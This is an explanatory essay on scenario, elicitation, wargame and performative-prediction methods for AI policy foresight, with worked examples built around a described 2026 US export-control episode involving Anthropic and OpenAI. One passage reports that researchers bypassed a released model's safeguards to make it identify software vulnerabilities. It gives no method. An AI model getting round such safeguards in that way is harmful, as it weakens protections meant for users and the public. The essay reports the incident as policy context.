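# Scenario and foresight methods for AI futures shaped by developers, states and regulators

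## What scenarios, elicitation and games are, and why reacting actors matter

Governments, companies and research groups use scenario planning, expert elicitation and tabletop exercises to think about the future when past data are a poor guide, and some now apply these methods to artificial intelligence. Much of what happens in AI depends on decisions that a fairly small number of actors have yet to make. These actors are the companies, states, regulators and other bodies whose decisions can alter the course of AI development. They watch one another, and each decision changes the conditions under which the next actor decides. A method that treats those conditions as fixed can lead to wrong conclusions even if all its facts were correct when it was written.

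Scenario planning began in military research. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote invented accounts of how a nuclear war might start and escalate. He took the word "scenario" from Hollywood, which had replaced it with "screenplay". *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) repeats the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name and that Kahn liked its emphasis on storytelling over forecasting. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's planning group at the oil company Shell brought the method into business. The group asked what oil-producing governments would want to do with their oil, and described a future in which those governments held back supply and the price jumped. Shell's managers had worked through something close to the oil shock of October 1973 before it happened, which established the method's reputation.

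People began applying these methods to AI later. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveyed the available tools, from novels to expert surveys, and knew of no participatory workshop or wargame on the long-term future of AI. He concluded that the field needed realistic role-plays, and this led to Intelligence Rising, a game about AI strategy.

### One question, four kinds of answer

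In June 2026 the United States put export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic three days after their release, following a report that researchers had got round one model's safeguards. Scenarios, elicitation and games would each have taken a different approach to the question of whether a government would restrict a new AI model after an incident.

A forecast gives the probability of an event or a value. In August 2025, 72 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, collectively gave a 10% chance that the United States government would hold a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI, the most capable models of the time, before 2028 (*Will the United States government have formal veto power*, 2025). On June 17, 2026, with the controls on Anthropic in force, Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* showed a 40% chance that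 a government body would legally require either company to restrict a general-purpose model before 2027. That market used play money and had few traders. A second Manifold market showed a 20% chance the same day that something comparable to Anthropic's case would happen to an OpenAI model, and its author promised to judge by the spirit of the question.

Some of the gap between 40% and 20% reflects the different sets of companies, and thin markets are noisy. But the wording mattered nine days later, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.6 to only a small group because the government had asked it to. It is unclear whether that was a restriction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) carried a White House official's statement that "no such permission is required or granted". The launch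 can count as a restriction in one market but not in the other, and a forecast that doesn't define "restrict" cannot be scored.

A scenario is a detailed description of one way the future could unfold. It is usually part of a set and often has no probability attached. Spaniol and Rowland found 405 sentences in the planning literature beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", and counted the words used in the 77 that were usable definitions. These definitions commonly describe a plausible, internally consistent story about the future that deals with outside forces and is presented alongside meaningfully different alternatives.

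To build such a set, planners often pick two critical uncertainties (questions they judge both important and open), take two answers to each and write up the four combinations. Here they might ask whether the government learns of a danger before or after release, and whether it acts by binding order or by request. In one of the four stories, officials recall a model that millions already use; in another, they reach a quiet agreement before launch. Metaculus staff and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, did something similar for the world of 2030. One axis combined the speed of AI's takeoff with whether one actor or several would lead, and the other ran from cooperation to competition. They then asked experts which developments would push the world toward each of the four outcomes.

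Planners often stop at four scenarios because the number of possible combinations grows quickly, as a review by Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI strategy, shows. One study it covers, on EU competition law, used a handful of variables with three to six values each, which gives 486 combinations. Another listed 14 variables, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers surveyed experts on each variable and used software to find four scenarios that captured the clusters in the answers, so the scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' judgment.

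Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing judgements, often probabilities, from experts. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. The organisers defined "led" to mean that the government decides when training starts and stops, and acquires the finished model. Participants followed the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi technique, in which they estimate alone, compare numbers and reasons, and then estimate again. The average median probability was 34%. A panel on model restrictions would likewise produce an estimate, a spread around it and a list of the reasons on which participants differed. Avin warns that such results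 depend heavily on which experts take part, and this workshop had only eleven participants.

In a tabletop exercise, or game, people play the roles of actors such as developers and governments, make decisions in turns and see the consequences. A facilitator runs the session, decides what the players' moves lead to, and can introduce an inject, which is an event that no player chose. For example, the inject might be a leaked report that a new model's safeguards have failed. The player who runs the commerce ministry has an hour to respond, the developer answers, and a rival with a launch due next week has to reconsider its plans. The organisers get a record of the moves and the reasons for them, not a probability. The record may include a move nobody had listed beforehand, such as using export law to pull a model from customers at home. Avin values role-play because opposing roles can bring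 out such strategies. He also notes that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail a session, and that its success depends heavily on the facilitator's skill.

### Conditions that the actors make themselves

All four answers depend on conditions: what the law allows, what companies plan and what the government has done before. Some conditions are fixed from outside, while others are endogenous, meaning that the actors' own decisions produce or change them. AI developers cannot change the date of a US midterm election, but their decisions can affect the result. After the November 2026 vote, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

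Whether a condition is fixed also depends on the actor. Convergence Analysis points out that a parameter one actor must accept can be a tool for another. In June 2026, Anthropic had to take export-control law as given, while the Commerce Department could use it. Much of the older scenario literature is hard to reconcile with this. Spaniol and Rowland find that definitions of "scenario" repeatedly refer to forces beyond the immediate control of the people who build and use the scenarios. Such definitions suit an oil company facing producer states, but they suit AI less well because the readers of an AI scenario may be the developers and officials whose decisions it describes.

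Early in June, an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which, as Fortune (2026) reported, companies could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 it barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Willison (2026) quotes the company's first statement, which said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. An administration official, quoted in the second Manifold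 market, gave the press a further reason, saying that the government had turned to export controls after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

By then the rival, OpenAI, had changed its plans. On June 24 Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a short list of partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's account of the earlier approach to Anthropic. OpenAI described its step as voluntary and said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

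The order against Anthropic probably strengthened a process that was already leading to OpenAI's change, but we can't tell from the public record by how much. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models. The Information wrote of a "new normal" after the showdown, and DW traced both interventions to the same worry about models that can find flaws in software.

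Either way, a forecast made on June 8 no longer described the same situation on June 26. Suppose a forecaster wanted the probability that the government would issue a binding order against OpenAI's next model. It depends on whether OpenAI agrees to a limited launch:

$$P(\text{order}) = P(\text{order} \mid \text{agrees})\,P(\text{agrees}) + P(\text{order} \mid \text{refuses})\,P(\text{refuses})$$

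Suppose, with invented figures, that before the Anthropic case a forecaster gives OpenAI a 20% chance of agreeing, and puts the chance of an order at 5% if it agrees and 30% if it refuses. The total chance of an order is 0.01 + 0.24, or 25%. After the case the government looks readier to act, so the chance of an order following a refusal doubles to 60%. OpenAI sees this too, so its chance of agreeing rises to 90%. The total is now 0.045 + 0.06, or 10.5%. An order has become less than half as likely, although the government is more willing to issue one. A forecaster who accounted for the government's greater willingness but held the company's plans fixed would have raised the forecast instead of lowering it.

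The same thing happens over longer periods. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, from unnamed sources, on a US rule of November 2026 that restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Chinese developer Moonshot expected its usual six months between major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it lost that access entirely. It was also stepping up efforts to rent computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. A trend line based on Moonshot's past releases would not account for the rule or these workarounds, and the rule's effect will depend partly on how well the workarounds succeed.

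### Two errors, and what it takes to show them

Actors who react expose these methods to two main errors. One is missing a discontinuity, which is a change much larger or faster than the earlier trend implied, or a break in how the actors behave. An exercise makes this error when it covers the right subject and period but doesn't allow for the change. The Trump administration's turn in the spring of 2026 was a break in behaviour. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that the administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", and that officials were pressing lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. The administration then revived the pre-release review of models that its own people had mocked, which was the opposite of what its earlier record suggested.

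The other error is over-weighting an actor, which means treating it as affecting the outcome more than it later did. A game about model restrictions that gave Congress the decisive move would have made this error for June 2026, when the executive branch acted alone. The same choice might be sensible for 2027, with a new majority in both houses, so a judgment that an actor is over-weighted holds only for a stated period.

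Showing that either error occurred requires a dated text, a claim or cast of actors stated in it, and a later event to compare with it. The date guards against hindsight, and a saved copy is better than a live page because web pages change. The claim has to be definite enough for the event to contradict it. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system for AI models whose framework the administration had not published. This is relevant to the Metaculus question about a formal veto but doesn't resolve it, because the answer depends on the word "formal" and outsiders cannot read the framework. A veto in 2027 would not prove the 10% forecast wrong either, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Only a run of such forecasts can show whether the forecasters were any good.

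Over-weighting an actor is harder to prove than a missed break, because an actor can shape events without doing anything visible. If OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 partly because it feared a government order, the government mattered a good deal to the launch even though no order came. The comparison therefore needs evidence of why people decided as they did, not just a list of who acted.

Writers create a set of scenarios to test plans against each one, so a scenario that doesn't come true is not necessarily a failure. If a set holds four incompatible stories, at least three must turn out false. A warning may also lead people to prevent what it describes. But a set has failed in an important way if events fall outside all of its stories, or if every story shares an assumption that proves false. And when a scenario gives specific dates, as the month-by-month narrative AI 2027 does, readers can check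 those dates like any other forecast.

### Whether foresight differs from forecasting at all

Practitioners often call scenario work "foresight" and distinguish it from forecasting. They say forecasting projects from past data and relies on hidden assumptions that fail when the system changes. In foresight, they lay out a cone of plausible outcomes, look for weak signals of change, and seek plans that hold up across the whole cone. The scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, whom Spaniol and Rowland quote, calls scenarios "perception devices" and says they come from causal rather than probabilistic thinking.

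Supporters of the distinction can also point to the weak record of AI forecasting. Convergence Analysis cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which Metaculus forecasters only narrowly beat chance. It attributes this partly to the lack of a reference class, a group of similar past events from which to take a starting rate. Other analysts, using a different set of questions, judged the record to be better but agreed that AI questions are harder than most.

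Critics reply that a good forecast is already a cone, because it spreads probability over all the outcomes, near or distant. It therefore contains everything in the unweighted cone, plus weights that a planner can use to decide what to prepare for first. In their view, forecasters who leave out part of the range have made a forecasting mistake and should widen the distribution, and no second discipline is needed to point this out. Defenders of foresight tend to concede part of this, since they too have to rank scenarios by plausibility. Convergence Analysis similarly says that most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which scenarios are likelier.

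The critics seem to be right about choosing between plans, but their argument is weaker on where the list of outcomes comes from. A forecaster can put 15% on "something else", but nobody can prepare for "something else", and a forecaster advised to widen the distribution still doesn't know in which direction. Before June 2026 a forecaster could have given a probability to export controls that shut off an American model for Americans, but only if someone had first thought of the possibility. Convergence Analysis proposes using scenario planning to help find the questions, then forecasting to estimate the odds.

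## Theory: forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can change the event it predicts, because people whose decisions affect the event can read it. A regulator who sees a high probability of an AI incident may act to prevent it, and investors who read that powerful AI is close may fund work that brings it closer. Social scientists call this effect reflexivity. It means that a forecaster can understand a situation perfectly and still be wrong, because publishing the forecast changed the outcome.

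The sociologist Robert Merton gave the effect its best-known name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He described an invented bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency spreads in 1932. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the account true. The prophet can then cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the start. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite the "suicidal prophecy", which most later writers call self-defeating. It changes behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. Neither occurs in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit.

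Merton also gave a real example. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Merton replied that the exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, since many Black workers had no job and no union after the First World War, and the employers who would hire them were those facing strikes. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions had since admitted Black members. This is a good test of reflexivity because the predicted outcome went away when unions stopped acting on the belief. Few claims about AI forecasts have comparable evidence.

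### An accurate forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. People react to a published forecast, and their reaction makes it wrong. If the forecaster then publishes a corrected forecast that allows for the reaction, people react to that one too, and so on, apparently without end.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about market prices, showed that an accurate forecast can exist all the same. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, puts their argument into one equation. Let $P$ be the published forecast and $R(P)$ the outcome that follows once people have responded to it. The forecast is accurate if

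$$P^* = R(P^*)$$

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, because putting it into $R$ returns the same value. The 1954 papers proved that one exists if $R$ is continuous (a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump) and bounded.

The proof for a single probability needs only a graph. A response curve plots the resulting probability on the vertical axis against the published forecast on the horizontal axis, both from 0 to 1, and a diagonal marks where the two are equal. Because a probability can't be below 0 or above 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The proof for several variables uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

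Suppose an AI incident has a probability of 0.4 if nobody acts. A regulator acts with a probability equal to the published forecast $p$, and action halves the risk. The accurate forecast solves

$$p = 0.4\,(1 - 0.5p)$$

which gives $1.2p = 0.4$, or $p = 1/3$. To check, a forecast of one third means that the regulator acts a third of the time. The risk is then 0.2 in a third of cases and 0.4 in the other two thirds, which averages to one third. A forecaster who ignored the regulator would publish 0.4, and the true probability would then be 0.32. Correcting to 0.32 moves the truth to 0.336, and correcting again moves it to 0.3328. Each correction leaves a fifth of the previous error, so the regress that worried Morgenstern dies out quickly here.

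A fixed point can exist even if no one knows enough to find it, because the forecaster needs to know $R$. Palacio-Vera stresses how much knowledge this requires, including how far the audience will believe the forecast. If the regulator is sceptical and acts with a probability of only $p/2$, the accurate forecast rises from 33% to about 36%.

There may also be more than one accurate forecast. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits" and "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be crowded. Trackers do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Among trackers, a forecast of either calm or panic will be accurate if people believe it, so the forecaster is limited by credibility. Where hermits make up a sizeable share of the group, the main obstacle is the usual problem of working out what would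 happen.

### When the response jumps

Regulators often respond at a cut-off instead of smoothly. Suppose a regulator acts only if the published probability is at least 0.3, and that acting cuts the risk from 0.4 to 0.1. Any forecast below 0.3 then leaves the risk at 0.4, and any forecast of 0.3 or more lowers it to 0.1, so every possible forecast is wrong by more than ten percentage points. The 1954 proof does not apply here because the response curve jumps over the diagonal without meeting it.

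Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can recover accuracy on average by choosing the published number at random. In this example, the forecaster would publish 0.3 a third of the time and a number just below it otherwise. The forecasts and the outcomes would both average about 0.3, since the risk is 0.1 a third of the time and 0.4 the rest. But incidents would follow 10% of the 0.3 forecasts and 40% of the slightly lower ones, so the method passes only tests that treat nearly identical forecasts alike. A government also seems very unlikely to accept a risk estimate that depends on chance. A simpler solution is to publish two conditional forecasts, 40% without action and 10% with it, which remain true whatever the regulator decides.

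Uncertainty about the cut-off can also restore a single accurate forecast. Suppose the cut-off varies with who holds office and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. For forecasts in that range, each extra percentage point makes action five points likelier and so lowers the risk by 1.5 points. An accurate forecast must then satisfy $p = 0.7 - 1.5p$, which gives 0.28. Yet a forecaster who starts at 0.3 and repeatedly replaces each forecast with the risk it would produce will never reach 0.28. The successive forecasts are 0.3, 0.25, 0.325, 0.2125 and 0.381, each further from 0.28 than the last.

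The philosopher Roger Buck misread Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem, thinking that a correct public prediction was possible provided the chain of corrections converged. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they called this a tempting mistake, because the theorem concerns whether an accurate value exists and doesn't depend on reaching it by trial and error.

Economists later disagreed about how far the result extends. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) held that most self-defeating predictions still have at least one correct version. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) used a general model of exchange under uncertainty to show that, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. AI policy looks closer to the difficult cases, because much of it depends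 on yes-or-no decisions by a few bodies. The combined response of a million depositors to a forecast may vary smoothly, but a single commerce department either issues an order or withholds it, so the response the forecaster expects jumps at the department's cut-off, unless the forecaster is unsure where that cut-off lies.

### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in models that score loan applicants or predict crime. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model rates them as risky. The high rate then makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts, whether or not it was false to begin with, so their term is broader than Merton's.

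They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the pattern of data that results when somebody puts a model with settings $\theta$ into use, and $\ell$ for the loss, a measure of the model's error. The best model, which they call performatively optimal, has the lowest expected loss on the data that it brings about itself:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

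A performatively stable model satisfies a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable model fits the data shaped by its own use at least as well as any other model does, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A different model might still have produced a more predictable world and had a lower loss in that world.

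For the regulator who acts with probability $p$, the stable forecast is one third. If the forecast is scored by squared error, the expected loss is $0.4 - p + 1.4p^2$, which is lowest at $p \approx 0.357$. At that forecast the incident happens only 32.9% of the time. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore overstate the risk by nearly three points, because the overstatement provokes more action, which makes incidents rarer and easier to predict. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that a forecast chosen to maximise its score need not be a fixed point. The incentive to misstate the risk is much stronger in the cut-off example, where publishing exactly 0.3 earns the best possible score although it is wrong by 20 points.

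In these examples, the forecaster's interest in the score reduces the danger, but it could as easily increase it. Perdomo constructs a case in which the true probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% receive the same excellent score, though the first makes the event very unlikely and the second makes it almost certain. Random forecasts close to 50% are well calibrated in this case, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecasts say. But they explain none of the variation in outcomes and receive the worst possible score. So neither calibration nor a good score shows that publishing a forecast did any good.

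Repeated updating means fitting a model, letting the world respond, and refitting the model to the new data, again and again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable model under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, so that its slope doesn't change abruptly. It must also be strongly convex, curving upwards like a bowl with no flat stretch at the bottom. Finally, the data must not respond too strongly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, updating may never settle. For a single probability scored by squared error, the third condition requires that raising the forecast by one point moves the probability of the outcome by less than one point. It moves by 0.2 points with the regulator who acts with probability $p$, which is within the limit, and by 1.5 points with the regulator whose cut-off varies, which exceeds it.

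Updating can also converge on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the updates converge on the worst model instead of the best. This happens when the response is weak enough for updating to converge but stronger than half the maximum that convergence allows.

Until recently, nearly all such guarantees excluded jumps in how outcomes respond to forecasts. Perdomo removed that restriction in 2025 for cases where the forecast changes only the outcome, not the facts it was based on. The method corrects its forecasts round by round, then picks at random among the prediction rules it used along the way. It works with cut-offs, such as when school counsellors give extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a set level.

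The number of rounds limits its use for AI policy. Even if the only test is whether forecasts match outcomes overall, one term in the guaranteed error at 95% confidence is $4\sqrt{\ln 20/n}$ after $n$ rounds. That is about 0.07 after 10,000 rounds but 0.69 after 100, which guarantees very little about a probability. The real error may be much smaller than the bound, but nobody will see as many comparable confrontations between a government and an AI developer as the thousands of students in a school district.

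Two reviews from early 2026 mostly reorganise the subject. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the subject to adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly changes an input to change a model's output. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the wish to steer events. A doctor who predicts an illness in time hopes to prevent it, and many people who publish warnings about AI would say they hope to prevent what they predict.

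### Moore's law and forecasts of AGI

The best-documented case in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as a description of a trend, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recount how it became a plan in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which let firms, investors and governments time their research and investment to match. Gordon Moore said in 1996 that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knows that a company that doesn't stay on the curve will fall behind.

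Moore's remark and the roadmaps are good evidence that the forecast influenced what companies did, but they don't show how much slower progress would have been without it. The doubling also depended on physics and demand, and there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare with. The case also falls outside Merton's definition because the trend was real before anyone adopted it as a target. In Palacio-Vera's terms, the chip makers were trackers, each keeping to the pace it expected of the others.

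Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, can also change what they forecast. Optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and make regulation look urgent, which may speed up development. Pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent, which may slow it down. The researchers add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

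This is plausible, but they argue for it from a proposed mechanism and offer only one historical case, Moore's law. They do not estimate how much money or how many researchers moved because of an AGI forecast. Such an estimate would be hard to make because impressive new models raise both forecasts and investment. For regulation, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since a government that believes AGI is near might fund a national project or restrict the companies building it.

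### Do race scenarios encourage races?

Some critics argue that describing AI development as a race helps to cause one. Merton had already given the example of two nations that think war is inevitable, respond to each other's "defensive" moves, and help bring the war about with their growing stockpiles. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied similar reasoning to AI, warning that race language could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder.

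Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors address this in their scenario AI 2027 by giving it two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leading developer slows down. They also say on its website that they are aiming for predictive accuracy, not recommending a course of action, and they invite readers to argue with the scenario.

The answer explains their intent but doesn't settle what effect the scenario has. If developers are trackers, each shortening its safety tests only when it expects its rivals to do so, then either "everyone will cut testing" or "nobody will" could come true once developers believed it. A writer therefore can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone. The slowdown ending is a better defence because it describes a second path that readers could also expect others to take.

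The critics still have to show that developers believe the scenario and act differently because of it. AI companies have many other reasons to hurry, including revenue, investors and government policy. Moonshot's search for computing power in Europe, for example, followed an American chip rule and can be explained without a published scenario. A frightening account of a race may also slow developers down. Sarma and colleagues note that a narrative may reinforce itself or provoke a regulatory response that changes the path in unintended ways.

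Neither they nor Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh measure how a race scenario affects a developer's decisions. Showing such an effect would require something like Merton's union case, where behaviour changed after a belief lost its influence, or internal records that trace a decision to what the decision-makers had read. An experiment could test part of the claim by giving two groups of players the same briefing, adding a race scenario for only one group, and comparing their choices. The claim is a reasonable worry with a familiar mechanism, but the size and even the direction of the effect are still unknown.

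### Scoring a warning that led to action

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes an epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads less than predicted, so the forecast looks wrong in hindsight, even though the measures may account for most of the difference. Counting this as an ordinary miss would penalize forecasters for giving a useful warning, but excusing every miss because people acted on the warning would make it impossible to judge any warning wrong.

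How a forecast should be scored depends largely on what the forecaster claimed. "There is a 40% chance of an incident this year" is an unconditional forecast, so the forecaster has to account for how the regulator will respond, and the forecast should be scored as it stands. "There is a 40% chance if nobody acts, and 10% if the regulator does" is a pair of conditional forecasts, and only one of them can be tested in any given case. If the regulator acts, the scorer should set the 40% aside and score the 10% against what happens. If the forecaster also gave a probability that the regulator would act, that can be scored too.

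This works only if the forecaster says in advance what kind of action would void the warning, and the regulator takes that action before the predicted date. A press release or a promise to investigate shouldn't be enough. The scorer doesn't need to decide whether the warning caused the action, because the forecast assumed no action and can't be tested either way. Causation matters only if the forecaster also claims credit for preventing the incident.

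If a regulator acts on a warning and the next year passes without an incident, that outcome is still weak evidence about who was right. Suppose a warner put the year's risk without action at 40%, a sceptic put it at 5%, and both agree that action halves it. With action, the warner expects no incident with a probability of 80% and the sceptic with 97.5%, so a year without one favours the sceptic by a factor of about 1.2. Without action, the same outcome would have favoured the sceptic by a factor of almost 1.6. Action weakens the evidence against the warner without removing it, so ten such warnings, each followed by action and no incident, would count considerably against the forecaster who issued them.

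Better evidence has to come from cases where nobody acted. If one country restricts a model and another leaves it available, outcomes in the second country give some idea of what the restriction prevented, provided the two faced similar risks to start with. Near misses also help, such as a test in which the model finds the flaw that the warning described. But governments tend to act where the danger looks greatest, so the cases left alone are probably safer, and judging a forecaster's warnings only by those cases will make the forecaster's record look worse than it should.

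## Published AI scenarios and how they represent actors

People who write AI scenarios have to decide how the companies and governments in them behave. They can let these actors make choices as events unfold, or fix their behaviour in advance and describe only what follows from it. The method used to build the scenarios largely determines how the actors are treated, but writers usually choose it for other reasons, such as keeping the number of scenarios small enough for busy officials to read.

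The simplest method places each scenario on a few axes, such as one running from open rivalry between countries to shared rules on AI. This reduces the behaviour of the American and Chinese governments to a single number. Readers can't tell from a score of 2 out of 5 which government refused to cooperate or what would have changed its mind. A foreign ministry needs that information, though a hospital deciding which AI tools to buy may not.

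Morphological analysis handles more factors. Planners list the possible states of each factor, compare each state with those of every other factor, and rule out pairs that could not occur together. Five yes-or-no factors give 32 combinations, and ruling out one pair of answers removes eight of them. An actor's decision can also be a factor, such as whether the United States nationalises its leading developer. But the method produces a list of end states without the order of events. If the United States and China have both nationalised their developers in one end state, the list doesn't show who moved first or whether the other was responding.

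Cross-impact analysis assigns each event a probability and adjusts it according to which other events occur. The forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in the 1960s because expert surveys at the time did not account for how events affect one another.

In a branching narrative, the writer tells a story in order, stops at marked points where a named actor has to choose, and follows more than one choice. This is the only one of the four methods that shows an actor weighing a decision. It also covers the fewest futures, because each branch takes many pages to write.

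### Export controls as a cross-impact example

Suppose a panel puts the chance that the United States tightens its export controls on AI chips next year at 0.6. The panel also considers whether a Chinese company will release a near-frontier open-weight model the year after, meaning one that anybody can download and run. It puts the chance at 0.3 with the controls and 0.55 without them. The overall probability of the model is

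$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.40$$

If the same panel had answered 0.5 when asked about the model alone, its answers would be inconsistent and the organisers would ask it to reconsider them. The calculation also gives each combination a probability: 0.42 for controls without the model, 0.22 for the model without controls, and 0.18 for each of the other two. A planner can then see how much the policy matters, because the chance of the model would fall to 0.30 if controls were certain and rise to 0.55 if they were ruled out.

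Real exercises include more events, and the work grows quickly. Ten events need ten starting probabilities and 90 judgements about how one event affects another. Software then usually runs a simulation thousands of times. In each run, it picks an event, determines at random whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others and moves on to the next.

The example so far leaves out the government's reaction. Suppose Washington, if it has not yet tightened controls, does so with probability 0.8 after seeing a strong Chinese model and 0.2 otherwise. By the end of the third year, the chance that controls are in force has risen to 0.81. The model exists in 44% of the futures with controls and 23% of those without. Early controls cut the Chinese company's chances by almost half in this example, but because the model often caused the controls, an analyst who looked only at the end states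 might conclude that controls had helped the company.

A list of consistent end states can be misread in the same way because it doesn't give the order of events. Cross-impact analysis can avoid this only if someone thinks to enter the reaction as a separate, later event. Even then, the analysis doesn't model the government's reasoning, and the government acts with probability 0.8 whatever it might have learned in the meantime.

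### MACTOR: scoring influence and positions

Michel Godet, a French economist, designed MACTOR, a method that starts from actors instead of events. The name is short for "matrix of alliances and conflicts: tactics, objectives and recommendations", and he published an account of the method in English in 1991. Participants first fill in a table of who can directly influence whom. A score of 0 means that one actor has no direct influence on another. Higher scores mean that it can disrupt the other's routine operations (1), projects (2), mission (3) or existence (4).

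They then add indirect influence. If one actor can affect a second, and the second can affect a third, the first has some hold over the third, limited by the weaker of the two links. With $D_{ij}$ as the direct influence of actor $i$ on actor $j$, the total is

$$M_{ij} = D_{ij} + \sum_{k \neq i,j} \min(D_{ik},\, D_{kj})$$

The June 2026 case contained a link of this kind, since Amazon's researchers affected Anthropic through the government. The table below uses invented scores for a government, an AI developer and the cloud company that supplies the developer's computing power. Each cell shows direct influence, followed by total influence in brackets.

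| Influence of | on the government | on the developer | on the cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | – | 3 (5) | 2 (3) |
| Developer | 1 (2) | – | 1 (2) |
| Cloud company | 2 (3) | 4 (6) | – |

For example, the cloud company's 6 is its direct score of 4 plus 2 for the pressure it can apply through the government. By row totals, the cloud company exerts 9 points of influence, the government 8 and the developer 4. By column totals, the developer receives 11 points and the others 5 each.

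Godet turns these totals into a measure of strength. He multiplies an actor's share of all the influence exerted by $I/(I+R)$, where $I$ is the influence it exerts and $R$ the influence it receives. This leaves aside a correction for influence that loops back to the same actor. Rescaled to average 1, the strengths here are about 1.25 for the government, 0.27 for the developer and 1.47 for the cloud company.

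A second table records each actor's position on each objective, from −4 (strongly against) to +4 (strongly in favour). For example, if the objective is a compulsory government review before any model launch, the government might score +3, the developer −3 and the cloud company −1. The plain sum is −1, so the opponents seem to have the advantage. When each score is weighted by the actor's strength, the sum is about +1.5 and the review looks likely to go ahead. If the table covers several objectives, participants can also count how often each pair of actors agrees, which points to possible alliances.

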